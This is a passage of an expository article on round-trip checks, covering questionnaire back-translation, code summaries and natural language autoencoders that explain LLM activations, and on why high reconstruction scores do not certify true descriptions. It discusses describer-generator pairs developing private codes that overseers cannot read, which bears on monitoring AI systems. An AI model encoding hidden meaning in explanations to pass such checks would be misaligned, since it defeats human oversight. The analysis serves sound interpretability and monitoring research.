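# What round-trip agreement between a describer and a generator certifies

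## How a round-trip check works

In a round-trip check, one party turns something (a program, a sentence, a list of numbers from inside a neural network) into a description. A second party, who sees only the description, tries to rebuild the original. The closer the result is to the original, the higher the description scores. Survey researchers have checked translated questionnaires this way for more than half a century, and AI researchers now use it to check explanations, summaries and test data that language models write.

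Suppose a hospital's software contains a short function, `over_limit`. It takes the doses of paracetamol, in milligrams, that a patient has had in the last 24 hours, adds them up, and returns True if the total is above 4,000. Elsewhere in the software, a nurse's request to open the drug cabinet goes through only if `over_limit` returns False. A language model (a program that reads and writes text; more on these below) gets the function without the rest of the software, and writes a summary:

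> This function adds up a list of doses in milligrams and returns True if the total is above 4,000. The pharmacy uses it to decide when to reorder stock.

A second model writes a new function from the summary. The programmers already have three tests. Two doses of 1,000 should give False, as should four doses of 1,000 (the total is exactly 4,000), and four doses of 1,000 plus one of 500 should give True. The new function passes all three, so the summary gets a perfect score.

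The summary's second sentence is false, because the function exists to prevent an overdose and has nothing to do with stock. The second model didn't need that sentence to write the code, and no test checks it, so correcting or deleting it would not have changed the score. An engineer who read the summary to decide whether she could safely remove the function could not tell from the score that the summary misstates the function's purpose.

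### The parts and the two directions

The original function is the *source*. The model that summarized it is the *describer*, the summary is the *description*, and the model that wrote the new function is the *generator*. A *comparison*, here the three tests, then yields the *round-trip score*. A person can also be the describer or the generator, and one model can be both.

Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, give the score a formula. Write $x$ for the source, $M$ for the describer, $y$ for a description, $M^{-1}$ for the generator and $\hat{x}$ for what the generator produces:

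$$\mathrm{RTC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim M(x)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat{x} \sim M^{-1}(y)}\big[\mathrm{sim}(\hat{x}, x)\big]\Big]$$

The function $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how well the rebuilt source matches the original. For code it is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The two expectations are averages, taken because a model may describe the same function differently each time. Allamanis and colleagues draw three descriptions, have the generator write one program from each, and average the three results. The formula compares $\hat{x}$ with $x$ but has no term that compares $y$ with $x$, which is why the sentence about the pharmacy passed the check.

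The generator can sometimes guess the code with little help from the description. If it can see the rest of the hospital's software, with a gap where `over_limit` used to be, the name and the cabinet lock may be enough. Allamanis and colleagues therefore run the generator again with an empty instruction ("TODO: Implement.") and subtract that result from the score to get what they call the forward lift. A lift near zero is ambiguous, because it can result from a useless description or from source code that is easy to guess.

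The hospital example is a *source-first loop*: source, description, rebuilt source. A *description-first loop* starts at the other end. Someone asks a model for a customer's email that is "angry but polite", hands the email to a second model, and checks whether "angry but polite" is the label that comes back. Later sections take up five settings:

| Setting | Starts from | Goes through | Comes back as |
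|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoders | numbers inside a model | a text explanation | rebuilt numbers |
| Explanation simulation | a model's behaviour | an explanation of it | predictions of the behaviour |
| Principles and constitutions | a set of preferences | a written list of principles | preferences predicted from the list |
| Synthetic evaluation data | a label | a test item written to fit it | a recovered label |
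| Code and formal specifications | a program | a summary or specification | a new program |

Synthetic evaluation data is the description-first case in the table. For constitutions, the check can run in either direction, because a developer can also start from the written principles and look for them in a model's behavior.

### Why people use it

The obvious alternative is to have someone who knows the source mark each sentence of the description true or false. That takes a minute for one hospital function, but for code in general it takes skilled programmers a lot of time, and Allamanis and colleagues complain that the resulting hand-made test collections cover only a narrow range of real programming. Their round trip needs no human labels, so they could score descriptions of code from 77 open-source Python projects that already had tests, without anyone writing a model answer.

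In other settings, nobody could supply the labels. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a method that turns a model's internal numbers into readable text. Nobody knows what the numbers encode, so nobody can judge whether the text is accurate. Anthropic therefore trained a second copy of the model to rebuild the numbers from the text. The round trip replaces the question of whether the explanation is true with the question of whether the rebuilt numbers match the originals, which a computer can check.

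The check also gives every description a score, which researchers can use to rank describers, track progress, and train models. Allamanis and colleagues note that a describer could recite the code and the generator could copy it back out, which would earn a perfect score. They think this is unlikely with ordinary models, but warn that it can "arise naturally" once someone trains models to raise the score.

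### Questionnaires

Round-trip checks, and the objections to them, are older than language models. Psychologists who want to ask the same questions of people who speak different languages need translations, which they often can't read. In back-translation, one bilingual translates the English text, and another, who has not seen the original, translates the result back into English. The researcher then compares the two English texts. Brislin (1970), in *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research*, had 94 bilinguals from the University of Guam, with ten languages among them, translate or back-translate six essays.

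If the two are identical, Brislin wrote, this would "suggest" that the version in the middle is equivalent to the original. He chose the word with care. Coulthard (2013), in *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires*, goes through the three reservations behind it:

- The two translators may share a rule for swapping words that aren't really equivalent, such as "amigo" and "friend". (Two models from the same family can share errors in much the same way.)
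- The second translator may make sense of a bad translation and so repair it.
- The first may carry English grammar over into the other language. Such a text goes back into English easily, and is worthless for questioning people who speak no English.

Brislin's remedy was to look outside the loop, at how people respond to the original and to the translation. Sinaiko and Brislin (1973), in *Evaluating Language Translations*, tested Vietnamese translations of military maintenance manuals this way. They gave each of 68 Vietnamese airmen one of three translations of the same helicopter text and ten questions to answer from it. The average scores were 6.1, 4.3 and 2.6. Error counts in the back-translations had ranked the three translations in the same order, as had a Vietnamese linguist who read them. This supports back-translation, though the study compared only three translations.

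Sinaiko and Brislin acknowledged, however, that their error count did not show which errors would leave a helicopter unsafe. For example, an instruction to carry out a test "in flight station" came back as one to do it "while in flight", which counted as only a *minor* substitution under their scheme. So they also had three-man crews adjust part of a helicopter's engine from the translated instructions, while an expert marked each of the twelve steps.

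Later experiments have mostly produced evidence against back-translation. In *Assessing the use of back translation*, Behr (2017) had native speakers check translations from a 2012 European survey against its back-translation records. Back-translation had raised many false alarms and missed many problems. When other people repeated the comparison between the original and the back-translation, they did not consistently flag the same flaws. In *How does back translation fare against team translation?*, Behr and Braun (2023) ran an English–German experiment using draft translations with 29 known issues. None remained after a team of translators discussed and revised the drafts, while 22 remained after back-translation. Most of these remaining issues seem to have done little harm. The researchers tested fifteen questions on survey respondents, and five drew significantly different answers in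 the two versions, but only one of those differences could be clearly attributed to a remaining error.

Some faults don't show up even in a flawless back-translation. The translation company cApStAn gives the example of translating the test question "How many sides does a hexagon have?" into a language whose word for hexagon means "six-sided figure". An accurate translation gives away the answer, but a back-translator would correctly write "hexagon", so the two English texts would match.

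The University of Michigan's guidelines for cross-cultural surveys no longer recommend back-translation and advise assessing the translated text directly. But back-translation is still the dominant procedure in organizational psychology, according to *Back-translation practices in organizational research* (Klotz, Swider and Kwon, 2023).

### Machine translation, there and back

Free translation websites brought the method back into use, among people who wanted to judge a site's quality but could read only one of the two languages. *Round-Trip Translation* (Somers, 2005) collected cases in which the method made bad translations look good or good ones look bad.

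Translating a text into another language and back can restore the original even when the first translation is bad, and can garble it even when the first translation is good. One system turned "tit for tat" into "melharuco para o tat", which is meaningless in Portuguese, and then back into "tit for tat". It had translated word by word and left "tat" unchanged, so reversing the steps restored the phrase. "Select this link to look at our home page" became quite acceptable Italian, beginning "Selezioni questo collegamento", but returned as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page." *Selezioni* can be a polite command or a plural noun, and the system translated it back as the noun. Someone who sees only the English can't tell which of the two translations went wrong.

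Somers also checked whether these accidents average out over longer texts. He ran four texts of about 100 sentences through five systems and scored both the outward translation and the round trip with BLEU, a measure of how many words and phrases a text shares with a reference version. The two scores had essentially no correlation (−0.04). A second measure gave a correlation of 0.61, still "nowhere near useful" for his purposes. He suggests that the systems fell back on word-for-word translation when they could not analyse a sentence, and that word-for-word output is easy to translate back. A hard sentence could therefore survive the round trip because the system had failed to translate it properly. He also notes that both measures count matching words even in nonsense, so human ratings might have given a different result.

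Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) argue in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* that modern systems largely no longer copy. They compared round-trip scores with ratings from LMArena, a site where users vote on models' answers, and found a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 would mean that both put the models in the same order). The comparison covered only three models, in two versions each, but the result is very different from Somers's twenty years earlier.

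A round-trip score can rank six translation systems correctly without certifying any single translation, and Skorobogat and colleagues accept that a correct round trip doesn't guarantee correct text in the middle. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) give a Finnish example in *M-GATE*. "Meidän piti mennä Thaimaaseen" is meant to say "We were supposed to go to Thailand", but the last word has the wrong ending (it should be *Thaimaahan*). The faulty sentence and the correct one have the same English translation. Three of the five models they tested also misjudged the Finnish sentence.

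### Language models, activations, fine-tuning and judges

From here on, the describers and generators are mostly language models. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable numbers (its *weights*) rather than hand-written rules. Developers train it on huge amounts of text, gradually changing the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. To write, the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The choice is usually partly random, which is why the formula above uses averages.

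The network computes many intermediate lists of numbers, called *activations*, as it turns input text into a prediction. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed while people use the model, the activations change with every word. They hold what the network has extracted from the text so far, but people can't read them directly. Natural language autoencoders are an attempt to put them into words.

*Fine-tuning* means training an already trained model further, either on a smaller set of chosen examples or to increase a reward, a number that is higher for better output. A round-trip score can serve as the reward. In Anthropic's method, the describer and the generator start as copies of one model and then train together, so what each learns depends on the other.

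Finally, a model can act as a *judge*, which marks a text according to grading instructions. In round-trip translation, the judge reads the original English and the English that came back. The judge that Skorobogat and colleagues used deducts one point for slight awkwardness, five for a significant change of meaning and 25 for a complete loss of meaning. It doesn't need to know Quechua or Amharic, which is much of its appeal, because models are least reliable as judges in such languages. But judges also make mistakes, and models tend to give higher marks to text they wrote themselves. Burkert and colleagues used a panel of judges from three different companies, measured this self-preference, and checked the panel's marks against those of professional annotators.

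A judge of this kind could also have compared the hospital's two functions. It would presumably have passed the new one because it does the same thing as the old one, even though the summary would still have mentioned the pharmacy. What can we conclude about a description from a high round-trip score?

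## What a high score proves, and what it cannot prove

A high round-trip score proves that the descriptions carry information about their sources, and it gives a lower bound on how much. It doesn't prove that the descriptions are true. Both claims have short mathematical proofs.

### A minimum amount of information

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one of 16 equally likely programs takes four such answers, so the choice has an *entropy*, $H(X)$, of four bits. A description $Z$ (the $y$ of the earlier formula) usually leaves some uncertainty about the source, $H(X \mid Z)$. The uncertainty it removes is the *mutual information* of source and description:

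$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X \mid Z)$$

To compute $H(X \mid Z)$ exactly, you would need the true probability $p(x \mid z)$ of every source given every possible description, which nobody has. Barber and Agakov (2003), in *Information Maximization in Noisy Channels*, put a generator's guesses in its place. Let $q(x \mid z)$ be the probability that the generator gives to source $x$ after reading description $z$. Then, for any generator at all,

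$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(x \mid z)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\log q(x \mid z)]$$

because no set of probabilities does better on this logarithmic score, on average, than the true ones. The left side equals $-H(X \mid Z)$, so

$$I(X;Z) \;\ge\; H(X) + \mathbb{E}[\log q(x \mid z)]$$

Suppose the generator reads a summary of one of the 16 programs and always gives the right program a probability of one half. The base-2 logarithm of one half is −1, so the summaries carry at least 4 − 1 = 3 bits.

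The bound can be too low but never too high. *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) gives the shortfall as the average distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the true probabilities and the generator's. A weak generator therefore makes good descriptions look poor, but no generator can make empty descriptions look informative. The same inequality explains why people train on reconstruction. $H(X)$ doesn't depend on either model, so better reconstruction raises the guaranteed minimum. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) uses this argument to justify training teams of learning agents on reconstruction.

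The bound concerns averages over many sources, so we learn very little from one function that passes three tests. $H(X)$ has to be the generator's uncertainty when it has everything except the description. Allamanis and colleagues roughly correct for this with a run that uses an empty instruction.

### One activation among a thousand

In 2026 Sviatoslav Chalnev, working independently of Anthropic, built a source-first loop for activations. He fine-tuned one copy of an open model, Qwen3-8B, to describe an activation from the model's middle layer in at most 128 words or pieces of words, and another copy to rebuild the activation from the text. To test whether the descriptions were specific, he sent 1,000 activations through the loop and checked which of the 1,000 originals was nearest to each result. The nearest was the correct original 95.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

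This test yields right and wrong picks rather than probabilities, so it calls for a different inequality, which Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, consider it arguably still the most versatile tool of its kind. If someone picks the wrong source with probability $P_e$ from $N$ equally likely candidates, then

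$$H(X \mid Z) \;\le\; h(P_e) + P_e \log_2(N-1)$$

The term $h(P_e)$ is the uncertainty about whether the pick is wrong. The other term covers the uncertainty about which of the remaining candidates is right if the pick is wrong. With $P_e = 0.043$ and $N = 1{,}000$, the terms are 0.26 and 0.43 bits, and their unrounded values sum to 0.68 bits. Choosing among 1,000 candidates takes 9.97 bits, so Chalnev's descriptions carried at least 9.28 bits.

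That is nearly everything the test could measure, but a high score requires little information. Ten independent yes-or-no facts can single out one of 1,024 sources, while an activation in this model consists of thousands of numbers. The rebuilt activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the originals (1 would mean the same direction), and Chalnev concluded that the text loses a lot.

Chalnev also cautioned that the 95.7% mostly meant "the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good". Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, treats the result as the earliest evidence that such training identifies activations without describing them. One of Chalnev's examples shows how this can happen. The original text was about Alice giving apples to Bob, but the description at the word "She" was about Sarah giving away marbles. Few texts involve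 a woman handing over counted objects, so the description rules out most other texts even though it gets both the woman and the objects wrong.

The information that survives the round trip may also not be the information somebody needs. Chalnev gave the model arithmetic problems such as "4 * 7 = " and had the describer describe the activation just before the answer. The descriptions mostly gave 5, 10, 12 or 15, whatever the problem was. A linear probe, a simple classifier fitted directly to the activations, identified the first digit of the answer without error on the medium-difficulty problems, so the activations contained that digit even though the describer left it out.

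### Swapping "cat" and "dog"

The definition of mutual information does not mention truth. If a describer always writes "dog" when the source is about a cat and "cat" when it is about a dog, the word still identifies which animal the source was about.

In October 2026 Denamganaï proved a general form of this for natural language autoencoders, and the proof carries over to any loop. Call the describer $D$ and the generator $G$. Let $\sigma$ be a *bijection* on texts: a rule that turns each text into another, never sends two texts to the same place and reaches every text, so that an inverse rule $\sigma^{-1}$ can restore the original. Swapping "cat" and "dog" wherever they occur is one such rule. Now apply $\sigma$ to everything the describer writes, and have the generator apply $\sigma^{-1}$ before it reads. With $\circ$ for "after", the new loop is

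$$(G \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ D) \;=\; G \circ (\sigma^{-1} \circ \sigma) \circ D \;=\; G \circ D$$

which is the old loop. Any score that depends only on what goes in and what comes back is exactly the same as before, whether it counts passed tests, measures cosine similarity or looks for the nearest of 1,000 candidates. The number of bits is the same too, since a reversible rule loses nothing. Chalnev's descriptions could have had every noun exchanged for another one and still carried their 9.28 bits.

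A person who reads the new descriptions in ordinary English does much worse. Write $J_M(D)$ for how well a reader $M$ can pick out true statements about the source with the help of $D$'s descriptions. Denamganaï shows that

$$J_M(\sigma \circ D) = J_{M \circ \sigma}(D)$$

Reading the swapped descriptions with the ordinary meanings of the words gives the same result as reading the original descriptions with a scrambled dictionary. The reader's success depends on whether reader and describer mean the same thing by their words, but the round-trip score does not. With the cat–dog rule, a reader choosing between "the text is about a cat" and "the text is about a dog" picks the false one every time. With a rule drawn at random from all possible bijections, the description is a random text whatever the source was, and the reader does no better than with the description of an unrelated source. So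 no round-trip score, however high, guarantees anything about what a reader will learn.

The proof applies only if the generator undoes the swap. An off-the-shelf generator that has never been trained with this describer interprets "dog" as dog, so the swap would lower the score, at least where the animal affects the result. Two models that train together lack this protection, because they get the same reward under every relabelling. But such pairs usually start from models that write ordinary English, and it isn't obvious what would push them towards calling cats dogs.

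Denamganaï notes that the propositions compare relabelled versions of one pair and don't exclude a correlation between the two scores among the pairs that training produces. Denamganaï tested two trained pairs and found signs of a private code in one of them. Whether the two scores correlate across trained pairs is an empirical question, and the answer can change with the systems. In machine translation, Somers found no correlation in 2005, but Skorobogat and colleagues found a strong one in 2026.

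The sentence about the pharmacy did not need a private code or joint training to pass the round-trip test. If a generator rebuilds the same program from $z$ and from $z'$, then $G(z) = G(z')$ and the two descriptions get the same score. Testing with an outside generator would therefore catch a describer that swaps "cat" and "dog", but would still miss any false statement that doesn't change the rebuilt program.

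### Digits that come back as themselves

Image researchers encountered the same symmetry some years earlier. A CycleGAN is a pair of neural networks that learns to translate between two collections of images, such as MR scans and CT scans, without matching pairs to learn from. Network $G$ turns images from collection $X$ into images of the other kind, and network $F$ turns them back. Training rewards outputs that look like they belong to the target collection, and it also rewards keeping $F(G(x))$ close to $x$.

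Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, proved that this leaves the translation open. Take a pair of networks with a perfect score, and let $\varphi$ be any reversible reshuffling of the images in $X$ that keeps every kind of image as frequent as it was. Then $G \circ \varphi$ and $\varphi^{-1} \circ F$ also have a perfect score, because

$$\varphi^{-1} \circ F \circ G \circ \varphi \;=\; \varphi^{-1} \circ \varphi \;=\; \mathrm{id}$$

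where $\mathrm{id}$ is the map that leaves every image as it is. They proved the converse as well: any two perfect solutions differ by exactly one such reshuffling. A collection of images with many symmetries therefore has just as many perfect "translations", and at most one of them is the one the user wanted.

To find out whether networks learn wrong mappings in practice, Moriakov and colleagues trained a CycleGAN to translate a set of handwritten digits into the same set. The natural solution is to leave each digit unchanged, but the networks tended to permute the digits, for example turning 2s into 6s and 6s into 2s. The training required the intermediate images to look like real digits, but a 6 meets that requirement even when it replaces a 2. Similarly, requiring the descriptions in a text loop to be fluent, sensible English doesn't make them the right descriptions.

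They also ran the test on brain scans, mirroring the networks' outputs left to right. The training loss (lower is better) only rose from 0.83 to 1.01, while agreement with the true scan fell from 23.8 to 15.4 decibels, a large drop. A common remedy is to add a penalty for changing an image that already belongs to the target collection. With that penalty at a moderate weight, mirroring raised the loss from 0.46 to 2.31, so the loss now distinguished the two solutions. But the remedy only makes sense when both sides of the loop have the same format. It doesn't apply to a describer, because an activation left unchanged is not an English sentence.

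### When the loop starts from a label

In a description-first loop, the label takes the place of the source, and the same bound applies. Suppose a model writes customer emails in four tones, including "angry but polite", and uses each tone equally often. If a second model recovers the intended tone 95% of the time, then by Fano's inequality the emails carry at least 1.63 of the label's 2 bits. This shows that the second model can tell the four groups apart, but at least three questions remain about whether the emails are good test items.

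Emails can score high without fitting their labels. If the generator opens every "angry but polite" email with "With all due respect", the describer can recover the label perfectly from those four words, even when the rest of the email is cheerful. The two models can also share a wrong meaning for a label. If both take "polite" to mean "formal", they will agree on the label even when the emails are formal and extremely rude.

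The score is also tied to difficulty, and in an awkward direction. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) measures how easy an item $x$ with label $y$ is for a model by how much the item raises the probability that the model gives to the label:

$$\mathrm{PVI}(x \to y) = \log_2 g'[x](y) - \log_2 g[\varnothing](y)$$

Here $g'$ is the model given the item, and $g$ is the model given an empty input. If the model assigns 25% to each of the four tones on an empty input and 95% to the labeled tone once it has the item, the item scores 1.93 bits. If it assigns the labeled tone only 10%, the item scores −1.32. Higher values mean easier items, and *Data Checklist* (2024) applies the same reading to whole datasets, so a dataset that contains more of this information is easier for that family of models. A developer who keeps only the items whose label comes back therefore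 also keeps the easy ones. An email with a negative score may have the wrong label, or it may be a subtle email with the right one, and the second model's failure looks the same in both cases.

The score doesn't measure coverage. The describer would recover the label as reliably from a thousand copies of one angry but polite email as from a thousand different ones. The label has only 2 bits of entropy, so the score can't reflect any variety beyond that.

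While preparing test material, Denamganaï had a model write false variants of true statements about a conversation. A variant stayed in the set only if a judge with the transcript preferred the true statement. A different model with the same transcript later scored 0.999 out of 1 on the finished set. Denamganaï points out that this near-perfect score is "partly built in", since the judge had already removed most variants that might fool a reader of the transcript.

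### Information for whom?

Mutual information doesn't measure how hard it is to extract the information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message whose public key is known. A reader with unlimited computing power could recover the plain text, so the encrypted message carries as much mutual information about any question as the plain text does, even though it is useless to an ordinary reader.

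Their alternative starts from a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that a given reader is able to use. In the terms of a source-first loop,

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(X \mid Z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[z](x)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to X) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(X \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(X \mid Z)$$

The infimum picks the predictor in the set that does best on average, and $\varnothing$ stands for no description at all. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, the result is ordinary mutual information, but with a smaller set it can be far lower. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the point that a representation may contain a great deal of information in total but very little that a reader limited to linear relationships can use. Variance explained, a common score for rebuilt activations, is usable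 information up to scale for a reader restricted to linear prediction with a fixed Gaussian error.

A round-trip score is evidence about what one particular generator can use, but an engineer deciding whether she can delete `over_limit` is a different reader and may need different information.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow when someone processes the data. For example, decrypting a message makes it readable without adding any information to it. That is roughly what an explanation of an activation is supposed to do, but Chalnev noticed a problem. A describer that can guess from the activation what the text was about may solve a maths problem by itself and put the answer in the description. Nobody can then tell whether the original model had also worked out the answer.

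Usable information, $I_{\mathcal{V}}$, can miss a describer that swaps "cat" and "dog". If both animals are equally common and a reader gives 90% to whichever one the description names, honest descriptions gain this reader 0.85 bits over guessing. Swapped descriptions lose the reader 2.32 bits, because the true animal gets 10% instead of 50%. But $I_{\mathcal{V}}$ can't be negative, because Xu and colleagues require every set $\mathcal{V}$ to include predictors that ignore what they read. It is also calculated using the best predictor in the set, so if one reads "dog" as "cat" and vice versa, swapped descriptions score as high as honest ones. A researcher who measures usable information by fitting a new reader to thousands of examples will teach that reader the swap. Someone with a single description and no examples can rely only on the ordinary meaning of the words.

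### Identification and discrimination

Chalnev's retrieval test required matching a description to the right activation out of 1,000. Denamganaï calls this *identification* and contrasts it with *discrimination*, which means telling a true description of one source from a closely matched false one.

A summary of the hospital's function can identify it and still be false. "Adds up a list of doses in milligrams and returns True if the total is above 4,000" would easily distinguish `over_limit` from a thousand other functions, with or without the sentence about the pharmacy. If two summaries differ only in the purpose they give, preventing an overdose or reordering stock, both still identify `over_limit` and no other function, but only one is true. A summary can also be true without identifying its source. "The user asks for help with an email", written about one conversation, is true of many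 others.

A source-first loop neither trains nor tests discrimination, because its score compares one rebuilt source with one original and involves no rival description. Denamganaï conjectures that this is why the skill fails to appear by itself. Two descriptions that differ in a single claim are almost the same text, so a generator that responds smoothly to text will rebuild almost the same activation from both, whichever is true. Descriptions of different sources differ in many places at once, so the generator rebuilds very different activations from them. Denamganaï expects the weakest version of the conjecture to be easy to prove and the strongest to be false, since in some data truth and reconstruction will happen to be correlated. The experiments are consistent with the conjecture. The judges, mostly language models standing in for people, could usually match an explanation to its conversation,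 but the explanation helped them little when they had to reject a false variant.

An overseer needs a score that discriminates between a claim and its negation, because judging whether the claim is true means choosing between them. For `over_limit`, the sentence about the pharmacy would earn the same round-trip score as its negation.

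## Natural language autoencoders: accurate reconstruction from false statements

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress its input into a smaller representation, usually a short list of numbers, and then reconstruct the input from it. In a natural language autoencoder, that representation is a passage of English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's method in full. The paper's measurements and several later replications show that a pair of models can rebuild activations well from descriptions that are largely false.

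### From an activation to English and back

A language model computes its activations in layers, one after another. The source here is an activation from one layer, roughly two thirds of the way through a *target model* such as Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale every activation to length 1, so only its direction matters.

The describer, called the activation verbalizer, is a copy of the target model. Its prompt asks for a description of a list of numbers, and the activation goes in at a placeholder where a word would normally be. The copy then writes four or five short snippets of text. The generator, called the activation reconstructor, is another copy of the target model, cut off after the layer the activation came from. It reads the description, and a simple learned formula converts its activation at the last word into a guess at the original activation.

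Unmodified copies can't do this. The describer was never trained on an activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore give both models a *warm start*. They cut ordinary texts off at random points and record the target model's activation at the last token (a word or piece of a word). They then show Claude Opus 4.5 each text and ask which four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. For a text about Korean history that broke off in the middle of "the Annals of the Joseon Dynasty", Claude's list included the formal style of a historical chronicle and the need to complete the title. The describer learns to write Claude's list from the activation, and the generator learns to produce the activation from the list.

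Claude has no access to the activation, so its lists are guesses about a model's "thinking" based only on the text. The paper describes the prompt as one that "deliberately leads the witness".

After the warm start, the two models train together. Write $h$ for the activation, $D$ for the describer, $z$ for a description it writes and $G(z)$ for what the generator rebuilds. The describer learns by *reinforcement learning*: it tries out descriptions, and training makes those with a higher reward more likely. The reward is the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation, with a minus sign:

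$$r(h,z) = -\lVert h - G(z)\rVert^2$$

In the version for open models, the describer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training scores them against one another. Training also adjusts the generator's weights to bring $G(z)$ closer to $h$.

Nothing in this reward requires readable text. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions degenerated into garble while reconstruction kept improving. The second safeguard is a penalty for drifting away from the warm-start style. With $D_0$ for the describer as it was after the warm start, training maximizes

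$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(h,z)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(D \,\Vert\, D_0)$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the describer's word probabilities have moved, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving them. The penalty keeps the English fluent. As Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out, neither safeguard makes the English true.

The round-trip score is the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE:

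$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - G(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. Suppose guessing $\bar h$ every time gives an average squared error of 0.5, and the generator reduces it to 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. An FVE of 0 means reconstructing from the descriptions is no better than guessing $\bar h$, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The warm start typically gives 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised the Claude pairs to between 0.6 and 0.8. FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size takes several times as much training as the one before.

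### Evidence that the descriptions improve

In general nobody knows what an activation encodes, but researchers can sometimes predict part of it. If a conversation makes a user's occupation obvious, for example, the model's activations probably encode it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five evaluations from cases like this and checked whether the descriptions contained the expected information. They ran the evaluations throughout training for three target models (Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6), and scores rose along with FVE.

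This is evidence for the method, since the reward doesn't include questions about occupations or anything else in the evaluations. Some of the gains are small, though. On a text classification task, the Opus 4.6 pair rose from 83% after the warm start to 86%. The researchers also acknowledge that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five evaluations. They use the evaluations to compare stages of training and don't claim that the descriptions work better than reading the text.

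FVE is less reliable for comparing describers across target models. The Opus 4.6 pair had a lower FVE than both Haiku pairs at every stage but did best on four of the five evaluations. However, the three models differ in too many ways for a clean comparison.

A second kind of support comes from *sparse autoencoders*, which also rebuild activations, but from a few entries in a large dictionary of learned directions called features. People or models label each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between the descriptions and the active features. The agreement is hard to measure precisely because features tend to stand for broad concepts and the descriptions are more specific. For example, a feature for royal history would fit a description whether it named the right king or the wrong one.

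### Right about the theme, wrong about the king

Errors like naming the wrong king are typical. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 pair on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into separate claims, check each claim against the text and grade how specific it was. For a text about Korean historical records, a thematic claim was that the content concerns records of the Joseon dynasty, an entity claim was that the text mentions a figure called Jungjong, and a detail claim was an alleged quotation. According to Michael Zhang and Alex Turner, whose own experiments are described below, the source texts supported 64% of thematic claims, 28% of entity claims and 24% of detail claims.

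Most of the false claims were still related to the text. One false claim, for example, was that the Korean text referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real collection of Korean historical records. True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The paper therefore recommends reading the descriptions for themes and trusting a specific claim more if it recurs.

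If a claim doesn't reflect the activation, removing it should do little harm to the reconstruction, so the generator might help identify false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting claims one at a time and measuring the change in reconstruction error. On average, deleting a true claim did more harm than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim did more harm than deleting an unrelated one. Both trends were noisy within single texts, and they call the generator "only a weak per-claim verifier".

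Šekrst and Geld doubt that it verifies anything. They argue that if the generator responded to truth, a false claim should have the same effect whether or not it was close to the subject. The observed order (true, false but related, unrelated) is what you'd expect if the generator responds to closeness, because true claims are on average the closest. This reading seems better, and it also explains why a near miss like the *Sillok* can survive training, because it pushes the rebuilt activation in the right direction, towards Korean historical records.

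Every claim in the deletion test was about the input text, which anyone can check, but overseers would rather know what the model is doing with the text. In a thought experiment by Šekrst and Geld, a description says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The list of words is already enough for the generator to locate the activation roughly. If the second part is replaced with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score changes only as far as the new wording shifts the rebuilt activation. This case resembles the sentence about the pharmacy, except that no engineer can look up what the activation is for. Šekrst and Geld concede that wording about a model's purposes can move the reconstruction. But nobody has shown that true claims about purposes move it further than false ones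 do, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their results don't extend to such claims.

### A pair that started from falsehoods

In July 2026, Zhang and Turner tested how much the final descriptions depend on Claude's initial guesses. They retrained the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using Anthropic's published code and a fifth of the documents, and varied only the text that Claude supplied for the warm start. With ordinary guesses from Claude, their pair reached an FVE of 0.70.

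They first tried two kinds of irrelevant text. In one run, each of Claude's lists ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", a sentence modeled on a saying of the Roman senator Cato. The sentence had no plausible source in Qwen, so if the describer kept repeating it, it could only have come from the warm start. The describer added the sentence to every description after the warm start, but stopped completely within the first 100 of roughly 780 reinforcement learning updates.

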